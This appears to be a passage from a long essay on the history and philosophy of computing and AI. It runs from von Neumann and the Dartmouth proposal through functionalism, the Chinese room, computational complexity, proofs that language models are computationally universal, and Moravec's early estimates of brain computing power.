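Von Neumann avoided calling computers brains. The historian Jonnie Penn (2023) reports in *Animo nullius* that at a 1948 symposium on the brain, von Neumann presented himself as an "outsider" who could speak only about idealised units. In 1955, while dying of cancer, he began a series of lectures comparing computers with brains. In the unfinished text he concluded that nerve cells mix digital and analog methods, so they are not truly equivalent to switches. This conclusion undermines the claim that brains and computers work the same way, but it is less of a problem for Turing's position, because he had already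 allowed that the brain was probably continuous and had asked only for an imitation.

### A narrower meaning for thinking

The phrase "artificial intelligence" first appeared in August 1955 in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a request for funding to hold a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) listed the abilities they hoped to give machines, including using language, forming concepts and improving themselves.

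Haigh calls this a retreat. Berkeley had said that all computers think, whereas the new field counted only a few activities that were hard to program. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll. (Berkeley's machine was not named after him, but Simon did first learn about computers from Berkeley's book, and he built a mail-order kit sold as a "genuine brain machine.")

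"Retreat" fairly describes the change in what counted as thinking, though the goals became much harder. Turing had already moved in this direction in 1950 when he asked for a program that could hold a conversation. The move follows naturally from universality, because if the same computer can run a payroll or prove a theorem, and only the second is thinking, the difference must lie in the program.

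Under this definition of the field, an activity tended to stop counting as intelligent once ordinary programs could do it. This happened to both chess and route planning. In 1968 a team programming a robot called Shakey published A*, a pathfinding method that became famous as a product of AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related method outside AI, and nobody called his work artificial intelligence.

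The Dartmouth proposal briefly makes the argument from universality. If a machine can do a job, McCarthy and colleagues wrote, one can program a computer to simulate that machine. They admitted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain. But they thought the main obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines they had.

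Turing had agreed that the program was missing, but he thought existing computers probably lacked enough storage too. Nobody in 1955 could know how much capacity intelligence needed, because nobody had an intelligent program to measure. Later forecasters who based their predicted dates on computing power took almost the opposite view.

The proposal's most important premise was a conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This premise did not come from universality. The proposers thought ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems.

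### Physical symbol systems

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell already had a program when they came to Dartmouth. They had designed the Logic Theorist with the programmer Cliff Shaw to prove theorems in symbolic logic. In January 1956, when they had only simulated it on paper, Simon told his students, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine."

The program treated a proof as a path through a branching tree of possible steps. The tree was far too large to search completely, so the program used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to drop unpromising branches. It proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

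Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current state with its goal, found a difference between them, and chose an operation that would reduce it. If it could not yet apply that operation, it set a new goal of making the operation applicable. Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, describes one of its proofs, which starts from "if R then not P" and "if not R then Q" and concludes after fourteen steps that P is never true without Q. Newell and Simon compared the program's steps with those of an engineering student who solved such problems while thinking aloud.

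Twenty years later they turned this experience into a general claim. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger expressions. It has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying expressions. It also needs two abilities:

- **Designation.** An expression designates something if having the expression lets the system affect that thing or behave in ways that depend on it.
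- **Interpretation.** If an expression designates a process, the system can carry out that process.

Turing's machine U does something similar when it reads DADDCRDAA on its tape and carries out the rule that this string describes. But Newell and Simon thought that designation became explicit only in 1956, with list processing, a style of programming in which a list can hold the addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking them which list finally held the data, and found it strange that symbols only led to more symbols.

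Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out to be such a system.

Universality supports only part of this. In his 1980 paper *Physical Symbol Systems*, Newell defined a small example system and showed that it was equivalent to a universal machine, as UCSD's *Reading guide* notes. So if one symbol system can behave intelligently, any other with enough memory and time can imitate it. But universality doesn't show that an intelligent symbol system exists.

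Universality does not support the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. A universal machine can imitate machines that are not universal, so an intelligent system might be quite unlike the computer that imitates it. Newell and Simon recognized this. They said their hypothesis went far beyond the usual argument that a universal machine can carry out any specified computation, and that logic alone could not establish it. Their evidence was the success of their programs, the resemblance between those programs and human problem solving, and the lack of equally specific rival hypotheses.

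Neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data, are now a strong rival to symbol systems. Their knowledge is spread over the strengths of millions or billions of connections instead of being written out in symbols. One could still call a neural network a symbol system because it runs on a computer, but then the hypothesis adds little to the claim that computers are universal. If symbols must play the role that Newell and Simon described, today's networks are good evidence that intelligence does not need them.

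### Administration and the first AI programs

Newell and Simon traced their idea of a symbol system through formal logic, Turing's machines and the stored program. Penn adds a source outside computing, Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. In it, Simon explained an organisation's actions as the product of many smaller decisions, each starting from premises supplied by someone else. He also described means–ends analysis, in which people work back from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. Penn argues that Newell, Simon and Shaw reused these ideas in the Logic Theorist to limit how much of the world's complexity the program had to handle.

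Newell and Simon acknowledged the connection. In a 1957 lecture to the Operations Research Society of America, they described their work as the next advance in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations. They chose Babbage as the profession's patron saint and credited Adam Smith with inventing the computer, because Smith had explained how to divide work into simple tasks. At first they also resisted the name "artificial intelligence" and preferred "complex information processing".

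Penn finds a similar pattern among researchers who preferred neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt based his perceptron, an early learning network, partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of how markets work without central control.

Money and equipment also mattered. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the Dartmouth workshop with $7,500 of the $13,500 requested. Robert Morison, a foundation official, wanted psychologists there to keep the group from "speculating too wildly on how the brain might work", but none took part. Seven of the roughly twenty core participants had ties to IBM. The Logic Theorist came from the RAND Corporation, a military research organisation with perhaps the largest computing facility in the world. McCarthy had never tried to program a computer before 1955, and he got access to one largely through an IBM-funded centre at MIT.

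Ali, Dick and colleagues go further in *Histories of artificial intelligence*, which introduces a collection of studies whose contributors repeatedly put management ahead of logic and technology. The introduction places AI in a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s.

Penn's case about Simon is convincing, but it is harder to extend to everyone at Dartmouth, because McCarthy and Shannon had worked on the theory of Turing machines and Marvin Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on neural nets. Penn himself describes the Logic Theorist as a product of both symbolic logic and administrative thought.

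This history also affects how much we can learn about minds from the early programs. Newell and Simon offered the resemblance between their programs and human thinking as evidence that people are symbol systems. But if Simon had first worked out his account of how people make decisions in offices and then built it into the program, he had put some of the resemblance there himself. The comparisons with students thinking aloud are better evidence, because the students could have solved the problems differently from the program.

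### Functionalism

Meanwhile, philosophers were working out what it would mean for a mind to be independent of its material. In 1960 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam compared mental states with the states in a Turing machine's table. The table defines each state by what leads to it and what it leads to, without specifying what the machine is made of. Putnam proposed defining pain in the same way, as whatever state is normally caused by injury and in turn causes distress and attempts to escape.

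In 1967 he used this idea against the theory that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. An octopus can presumably feel pain, although its brain is very unlike a human one. If pain were one physical state, octopuses and people would both have to be in that state when they felt pain. The alternative is that different materials can produce the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

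In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. Functionalism holds that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, including its inner causes and effects as well as its inputs and outputs. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant organisation is a computation. One can accept functionalism and reject the computational version, because an organisation may depend on processes that are not computations.

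Multiple realizability is easy to confuse with universality, but the two are nearly opposites:

| Claim | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The machine | The program it runs |
| Multiple realizability | The organisation | The material that has it |

Universality and multiple realizability do not imply each other. One could build Turing's clicking wheel from brass, relays or water pipes, so it is multiply realizable, but it is not universal. A computer could also be universal even if only one material could be used to build it. Newell and Simon likewise listed universality and the possibility of building a system with "multiple technologies" as separate parts of their concept.

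Anyone who defends the idea that minds are interchangeable must therefore show that a mind depends only on organisation, that this organisation is a computation, and that a computer imitating a brain shares the brain's organisation as well as its outputs.

Putnam later turned against functionalism. In 1988 he argued that even a rock runs every program of a certain simple type, if we can match its physical states to the program's steps freely enough. The usual reply is that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs, which a rock would not. This reply preserves the idea of running a program, but makes it depend on the causes inside a machine as well as on what the machine happens to do.

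### The Chinese room

Searle attacked computational functionalism in 1980 with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the symbols against the rules to find which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he understands none of them. A computer running those rules as a program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

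The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

In *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, Yee uses universality to show what is wrong with this answer. The man is acting as a universal machine, and the rule book describes a second machine for him to imitate. There are two computations, even when both happen in the man's head, and what is true of one need not be true of the other. Yee compares a pocket calculator with a computer running a calculator program. The computer's basic procedure is to follow whatever instructions it receives, and only the machine it imitates is an adding machine.

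So the man's ignorance of Chinese does not show whether the imitated machine understands it. Yee says that to establish that the machine does understand, one would have to trust conversation as a test of understanding, or know that the machine does what a Chinese speaker's brain does.

Yee also points out that even if Searle were right about universal machines, his argument would not cover Turing machines built for a single job. A machine with a mind would still be possible, but computers would no longer be interchangeable where minds are concerned, because a special-purpose machine might understand Chinese while a general-purpose computer that imitated it perfectly did not.

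In the reply closest to Turing's argument about brains, the program imitates every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with each valve corresponding to a connection in the speaker's brain. He thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything, because the pipes copy the pattern of firing but leave out the brain's power to produce mental states. But he had to prove that the pipes lack this power, and he only assumed it. Someone who knew only that a brain consists of wet cells passing chemicals to one another might find it just as hard to believe that a brain understands Chinese.

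### Block's nation and Block's table

The American philosopher Ned Block had used a similar story in 1978. He imagined persuading the people of China, then about a billion, to act out the organisation of a human mind for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and follows a few simple rules about when to signal others. Together they control an artificial body. If functionalism is true, the nation briefly has a mind and may feel pain, which Block thought was very hard to accept.

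Putnam had anticipated something like this. His 1967 definition excluded anything with parts that can themselves feel pain, to rule out swarms of bees. Block objected that the exclusion was arbitrary. He imagined creatures so small that their spaceships could replace the particles in someone's body without changing how the body works. It would be odd if the person stopped having a mind because the new particles had creatures inside them.

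The nation of China thought experiment shows that functionalism has surprising consequences, but surprise is weak evidence about an arrangement that nobody has ever seen. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, gave an argument for functionalism in the 1990s. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single cell was replaced or fade while the person went on sincerely reporting vivid experiences. Chalmers thought both unlikely and concluded that consciousness would remain. The argument is good if a chip can take over everything a nerve cell does that matters to the mind, but critics of functionalism doubt that it can.

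In 1981 Block argued that a machine that only looked up its replies in an impossibly large table of conversations would be no more intelligent than a toaster. His example shows that if minds depend on inner organisation, giving the same answers as a person is not enough to have a mind. Functionalists can agree, since the table gives a person's answers without being organised anything like a person. The example does not, however, give a reason to doubt the intelligence of a real computer that talks well.

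### Whether a mind has to be alive

Seth's 2025 article restarted the argument over whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of. He defends biological naturalism, Searle's name for his own view. In Seth's version, only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He thinks current kinds of AI are unlikely to be conscious, but that consciousness would become more plausible in machines more like brains or more like living things.

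Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is what a system can do, from consciousness, which a system has if being that system feels like something. He thinks people expect the two to occur together in machines because they do in humans. He objects to saying that chatbots "hallucinate", because the word suggests that they have experiences, and prefers "confabulate". The claim that the same mind could run on different hardware could therefore be true of intelligence and false of consciousness.

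One of Seth's arguments is that brains may depend on processes that no Turing machine can compute exactly, such as continuous electrical fields. Because brains are noisy, this is a weak argument against a computer imitating their behaviour. But Seth is asking what consciousness requires, and nobody knows whether an approximation good enough for behaviour would also be enough for experience.

His point about time is that only the order of steps matters in Turing's kind of computation. A computer could run a simulated brain for a second, stop for a century and continue with the same results. In a living brain, the exact timing of signals matters, and chemical activity never stops. If consciousness depends on these things, a computer could imitate a conscious brain correctly at every step without being conscious. Universality would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how long each step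 takes.

Some of Seth's critics accept much of his position. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological view but thinks Seth probably took a wrong turn by basing it on predictive processing, the theory that brains work by constantly predicting their inputs. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view essential to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but points out that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. This is a serious problem, because if a machine could have those properties without being alive, life itself would not matter for consciousness.

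*Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. Seth's essay for general readers, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for essays in English. In *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Gardels contrasts it with an earlier essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who has argued elsewhere that life is a form of computation. If so, being alive would not be enough to distinguish brains from computers.

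Searle used to say that a simulated storm does not get anyone wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the standard reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Both examples are correct, because rain needs water and addition needs only the correct steps. Functionalists think consciousness is like addition, and Seth thinks it is more like rain. No experiment has settled which view is right. A computer's behaviour alone cannot settle it, because both sides can accept that a good enough simulation would say everything a conscious person says.

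## Why computers that are equal in principle differ in practice

Turing's theorem about U sets no limit on how long an imitation takes, and the delay can run from hours to millions of years.

### The cost of imitation

When one computer imitates another, how much slower it runs than the original depends on the two machines. In the 1960s mathematicians worked out the slowdown for Turing machines with several tapes. These are closer to real computers than Turing's original design, because at each step they can read and write one square on every tape and move each tape separately.

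A machine with one tape can imitate a machine with several by recording all the tapes side by side on its own and marking the square that the other machine is scanning on each. But after T steps these marks may be about 2T squares apart, so imitating a single step can mean crossing the whole record and coming back. The total number of steps therefore grows with the square of T. Some tasks need this many steps on one tape, such as checking whether a text reads the same backwards. A machine with two tapes can copy the text and run through the two copies in opposite directions, but a machine with one tape has to move between the two ends for almost every letter.

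A second tape makes imitation far cheaper. In 1966 Hennie and Stearns, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, proved that a machine with two tapes can imitate T steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about T × log T steps (the logarithm is to base two). Their machine does not walk to the symbols it needs. It shifts its record so that those symbols are always in one "home" column, and uses the second tape for copying. Shifting the whole record every time would again cost T squared, so they left slack in it:

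1. On each side of home, the tape is divided into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on. Each area has room for twice as many symbols as it holds at the start.
2. Most steps move only a few symbols near home. When the nearest areas are full or empty, the machine tidies up a longer stretch.
3. Tidying as far as area number i costs about 2^i moves, but the machine has to do it at most once in every 2^(i−2) steps. Each area therefore adds about the same cost per step.
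4. In T steps the machine never needs more than about log T + 2 areas, so the total is proportional to T × log T.

The same method gives a universal machine with the same kind of overhead. Here is what the two bounds mean for a computation of a trillion steps, on machines that do a billion steps a second:

| How the computation runs | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| On the original machine | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
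| Imitated on two tapes (T log T) | 4 × 10^13 | 11 hours |
| Imitated on one tape (T squared) | 10^24 | 30 million years |

The table leaves out a constant factor that depends on the machine being imitated. If that factor were 100, the 11 hours would become about six weeks.

Very small universal machines can be much slower. Shannon asked in 1956 how few states and symbols a universal machine needs, and in 1962 Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols. For decades these tiny machines seemed exponentially slow. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) traces this to the way they recorded the tape of the machine they were simulating, as a number written out in strokes. Forty squares of 0s and 1s can then need a trillion strokes. *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* proves that these machines are faster than that, needing at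 most about T^8 × (log T)^4 steps to simulate T steps of another machine. For a trillion-step computation, that bound is still more than 10^102 steps.

Real computers avoid most of this because they can go straight to a numbered place in memory, as Turing had pointed out when planning the ACE. When one ordinary computer imitates another of similar design, it usually takes a fixed number of its own instructions, perhaps ten or a hundred, to carry out each instruction of the other.

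An imitation can also use less memory by taking more time. The old general method for running a T-step computation in little memory needed about T / log T squares, which is 25 billion for a trillion steps. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) reduced this to roughly √(T log T), or about six million. The new method repeatedly recomputes results instead of storing them, so it can take enormously longer.

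### Polynomial and exponential time

Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In exponential time, each small increase in size multiplies the number of steps. Multiplying two thousand-digit numbers by the school method takes about a million steps, while finding the factors of a thousand-digit number by trying every possible divisor could take about 10^500 steps.

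Gödel showed why this mattered in a 1956 letter to von Neumann. Turing had proved that no method can decide, for every formula, whether it is provable. But a computer can always decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, by trying every string up to that length. For n = 1,000 there are at least 2^1000 strings, too many to try before the stars burn out. Gödel wrote that a machine that needed only about n squared steps, if one existed, could take over the mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions, yet computability theory makes no distinction between that machine and the one that tries every string.

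The Turing machine overheads given above are all polynomial, even T^8. Many computer scientists went further and adopted what is now called the extended Church-Turing thesis. The ordinary thesis sets no limit on time, but the extended one holds that a Turing machine can simulate any realistic computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. (Most versions let the Turing machine toss coins.) If the extended thesis is true, whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time doesn't depend on the kind of computer.

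Quantum computers are the main challenge to the extended thesis. An exact description of n quantum bits can require 2^n numbers. For 300 quantum bits, that is about 10^90 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so an ordinary computer could not simulate a quantum computer of that size by storing them all. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring whole numbers in polynomial time, which no known method for ordinary computers could match.

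This would disprove the extended thesis only if no fast method exists for ordinary computers. Proving that none exists would also prove the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. The ordinary thesis is unaffected either way, since a Turing machine can do whatever Deutsch's quantum computer does, given enough time. For simulating brains, the question matters only if brains use quantum effects to compute. Few scientists think they do, because warmth and water quickly destroy the delicate quantum states.

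### A table of every conversation

The size of a table with a sensible reply for every possible conversation shows how little the word "computable" can mean in practice.

Suppose a conversation is limited to 1,000 characters, each chosen from 30 symbols. There are then 30^1000 possible conversations, or about 10^1477. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two choices made sense at each point, there would still be about 10^301 sensible ones.

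Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) cites a cosmological estimate that no process we could observe involves more than about 10^122 bits. A table of all possible conversations would exceed that limit once the conversations reached 83 characters, about the length of one short sentence.

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, used such a table to argue against people who say a computer could never pass Turing's test, with Penrose as his main example. People decide whether they are talking to a person after a limited exchange, for which Aaronson allowed a generous 10^20 bits. A table could cover every exchange of that length, so no one can use the theory of computability to show that passing the test is impossible. Anyone who thinks it is impossible has to argue that every program that could pass would need too much time or memory, be too long,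 or be too hard to find.

Penrose had considered lookup tables, and replied that a computer might contain a list of true theorems by pure luck, but that the real question is how one decides which theorems are true. Aaronson thought this gave up the argument, because Penrose had set out to find something that people can do and computers can't, and was now asking what went on inside the computer. He suggested that Penrose could better claim that any program able to pass the Turing test would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that none would do much better than the table. That claim was not obviously false, but Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for it.

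There is now good evidence against the idea that only something like the table could talk sensibly. Language models, which are programs trained to continue text, keep up sensible conversations far longer than 1,000 characters, though a long enough interrogation might still expose them. One with 540 billion adjustable numbers takes up about 10^13 binary digits, which fits on an ordinary disk.

Aaronson also doubted that people can efficiently solve problems that are intractable for computers. People are worse than computers at factoring, for example. He granted that people were much better at noticing patterns. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. Given this problem as a formula, standard programs for solving logical puzzles would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. But that is a weakness of those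 programs, and a language model can explain in a sentence why there are too few holes.

The difference between the table and a short program may also matter for Searle's Chinese room. Several of Searle's critics replied that his story makes people imagine something as crude as a table. They argued that a program that talked well would have to represent concepts, learn and reason, much as a mind does, to be small and fast enough to exist. Aaronson found this very interesting but was reluctant to conclude that efficiency could make a program conscious, and his own argument is only about what a computer can do.

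### Whether learning to be human-like is intractable

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested another possibility to Aaronson, that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but finding it would take exponential resources. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved something like this about machine learning. They concluded that AI systems made in the near future can be no more than decoys.

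In their version of the problem, a learner receives examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The learner has to find a program, within a length limit, that responds appropriately more often than random guessing would. The margin over guessing can be small, and the learner doesn't have to find such a program every time.

The proof starts from a different problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. A source provides examples, each a string of digits labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. A fast learner would make this easy, because one could train it on some of the examples and test the resulting program on others. If the program did noticeably better than a coin toss, the first case would hold. So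 if this problem is intractable, no fast learner can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this argument. The proof rules out a learner that works on every source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour is only one source, and it is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A learner could do well on human behaviour even if it failed on, say, the output of a code designed to be unbreakable.

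To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced "human behaviour" in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, although computers had been doing so well since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

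One possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to follow any algorithm, which would mean their behaviour includes examples as hard as one likes. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the examples include what they wrote along the way. He also points out that real learning systems have built-in tendencies that suit some kinds of data. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to photographs. A repaired proof would first have to define "human-like" precisely, then show that no such tendency could suit human behaviour.

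Guerzhoy is right, and his objection removes the support for the claim about human-like AI. His argument doesn't show that such AI is feasible, and he doesn't claim it does.

The abilities of trained models in 2026 make the original conclusion even harder to believe. These models write software, prove new theorems and answer questions on almost any subject, all much better than random guessing would. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations get longer without limit, so no list of successes could refute it, nor could it show that any particular system is a decoy. Van Rooij and colleagues may still be right that current models think very differently from people, but the evidence would have to come from studying the models.

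### Hardware that suits some ideas

The available hardware also affects which ideas people try. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. An idea can look like a failure for decades because nobody has a suitable machine to run it on.

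Neural networks, for example, need huge numbers of multiplications that don't depend on one another. A conventional processor does only a few at a time, while graphics chips, which engineers had developed for video games, do thousands at once. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks began to beat other methods decisively only after people ran them on these chips. A slow computer in 1990 could have run the same program and, with enough memory, produced the same results, but it would have taken centuries. Jack Good had guessed in the 1960s that an intelligent machine would need highly parallel hardware.

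Hooker expects specialised chips to make this worse, because they speed up the ideas they were built for and make it more expensive to try others. This also makes it harder to judge a method by its results, since one approach to AI may do better than another partly because the chips suit it.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to develop neural networks, has proposed going further and giving up the separation of software from hardware. Maintaining that separation in digital computers takes extra resources, because engineers must force each component to behave as a clean 0 or 1 so that a program gives the same results on any chip with the same instruction set. A trained network is a list of numbers that people can copy as often as they like. Hinton calls such computation immortal because the knowledge survives when a computer breaks.

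The alternative is to let the physics of the hardware perform the computation. In an analog circuit, for example, applying a voltage across a resistor carries out a multiplication with very little energy. The drawback, as *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, is that manufacturing leaves small differences between circuits, so a network has to learn to work with the quirks of its own device, and what it has learned doesn't carry over to another. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because, as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him, "it dies with the hardware." Its knowledge can be passed on only by teaching, for example by training a second device to give the same answers as the first.

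Universality still applies to mortal computation. A digital computer could simulate the analog device, quirks included, as accurately as the device's own noise makes worthwhile. But someone would first have to measure all the quirks, and the simulation would use up the energy that the analog design was meant to save. Brains pose the same problem. Each person's connections suit that person's own nerve cells, and nobody can read them out as a list of numbers. So even correct estimates of a brain's computing power don't show what it would take to reproduce one on digital chips.

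*Mortal Computation* (2023) uses the term more broadly, for systems whose software and hardware develop together and that act to keep themselves in existence. This meaning is closer to Seth's view of living things than to Hinton's point about circuits.

### Language models as universal computers

Since 2023 several researchers have proved that particular language models are universal computers, but universality has little to do with how capable a model is.

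A language model reads a limited amount of text at a time, so by itself it has a finite number of states and cannot be universal. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) added an outside memory to Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model. A simple loop fetched a written instruction from the memory, gave it to the model and stored the result. Schuurmans wrote instructions for a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the 30 combinations of state and symbol reduce to 29 different cases. The model answered all 29 correctly. Because it was set to give the same answer whenever it received the same text, it would continue to imitate the machine correctly indefinitely.

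Schuurmans admitted that the model's behaviour was "brittle". Several other models failed. This one was a universal computer, but he could not get it to reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, then do that, otherwise do something else", which beginners learn on the first day of a programming course. He had to rewrite all of those instructions in a simpler form.

The next proof needed no separate memory. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt containing 2,027 rules. The model reads the first two symbols of a long string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to the rules, and moves along by one place. The string serves as the tape. The researchers checked that the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

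The overhead is very large. Each rule looks at two neighbouring symbols and in effect rewrites the first, so information moves left easily but has to go the long way round to move right. If the string has n symbols, imitating one move to the left takes 2n calls to the model, and imitating one move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 1,000 symbols, a single move to the right takes about a billion calls, or more than thirty years at one call a second. The imitated machine is itself an inefficient universal machine, so a useful program would take many such moves.

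The proof also shows how little a system needs for this kind of universality. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that, under the same arrangement, a model that predicts each symbol from only the previous three can imitate any Turing machine. Such a model is a table that lists the next symbol for each sequence of three, and nobody would expect it to hold a conversation. The growing string and the loop that feeds it back to the model supply the unlimited memory.

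Theorists have found something similar for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it produces. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that when a transformer has to answer immediately, nearly all known results limit it to problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. But it can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of intermediate steps it can write out first. This helps explain why models do better when they work through a problem in writing.

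But results like these show only that some setting of the network's numbers would perform the task. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of this research concerns what transformers can express, not what they can learn. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a similar distinction and finds that practical transformers operate "far inside" the limits of their design.

One proof covers even untrained networks. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) first reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt that makes a Llama 4 model apply them all. They then took networks whose numbers were random and kept those numbers fixed. Instead of using a prompt, they trained a codebook that translates the symbols of the rules into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain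 size, networks of several different designs applied every rule correctly. The codebook accounts for part of this result, because it was trained on exactly those rules.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model easier to program, because people can then give it instructions in ordinary language, but does not make it universal. They also argue that a trained model's failures at reasoning or planning don't come from an inherent limit on what it can compute, because some prompt would have produced the right behaviour if anyone had found it.

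This is true, but it would also excuse the failures of the random network and Zuse's Z3. For a hard problem, a working prompt might have to contain a complete algorithm, in which case the person who wrote it has done the difficult part. Trained and untrained models are both universal, but a trained model can turn a vague request into a working program, while an untrained one produces gibberish. Finding out what a model can do therefore requires testing it on real tasks, with limits on time and help. Lewandowski and colleagues themselves accept that computational complexity limits what anyone can get a model to do in practice.

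## Forecasting intelligence from computing power

If the right program would make any sufficiently large and fast computer intelligent, one can try to forecast when the hardware will be ready by estimating how much computing a brain does and working out when people will be able to buy that much. This method requires no theory of intelligence, but it assumes that someone will have found the program by then.

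### A million times too slow

In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford, working on computer vision. His laboratory's PDP-10, the standard machine in AI research, was far too slow for the work. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that weak computers were distorting the whole field, because researchers were looking for methods that could run on their machines even where nothing suggested that such methods existed.

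Hans Moravec argued that intelligence might not be so hard to build, because evolution had produced it more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, yet a film showed an octopus working out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. He compared AI to flight, which is very difficult with a weak engine, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly."

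To find out how much power was enough, he compared the PDP-10 with human vision:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as an image of a million points.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on the image, such as picking out edges. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 such operations a second.
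3. A PDP-10 running carefully written code would need 160 seconds for one of them.
4. The PDP-10 was therefore 1.6 million times too slow.

He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

Moravec also wanted a scale that would apply to any machine or nervous system, whatever its design. He measured how many different states a system could move to, and how quickly. For a system that can go to any of N equally likely states in time t:

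power = log₂(N) / t bits per second

In a microsecond, the PDP-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 places in memory. That is 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, per microsecond, or 27 million bits a second. He reduced this to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions give the same result when reordered. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that could each switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second, and he put the ratio between the two rates at about a million.

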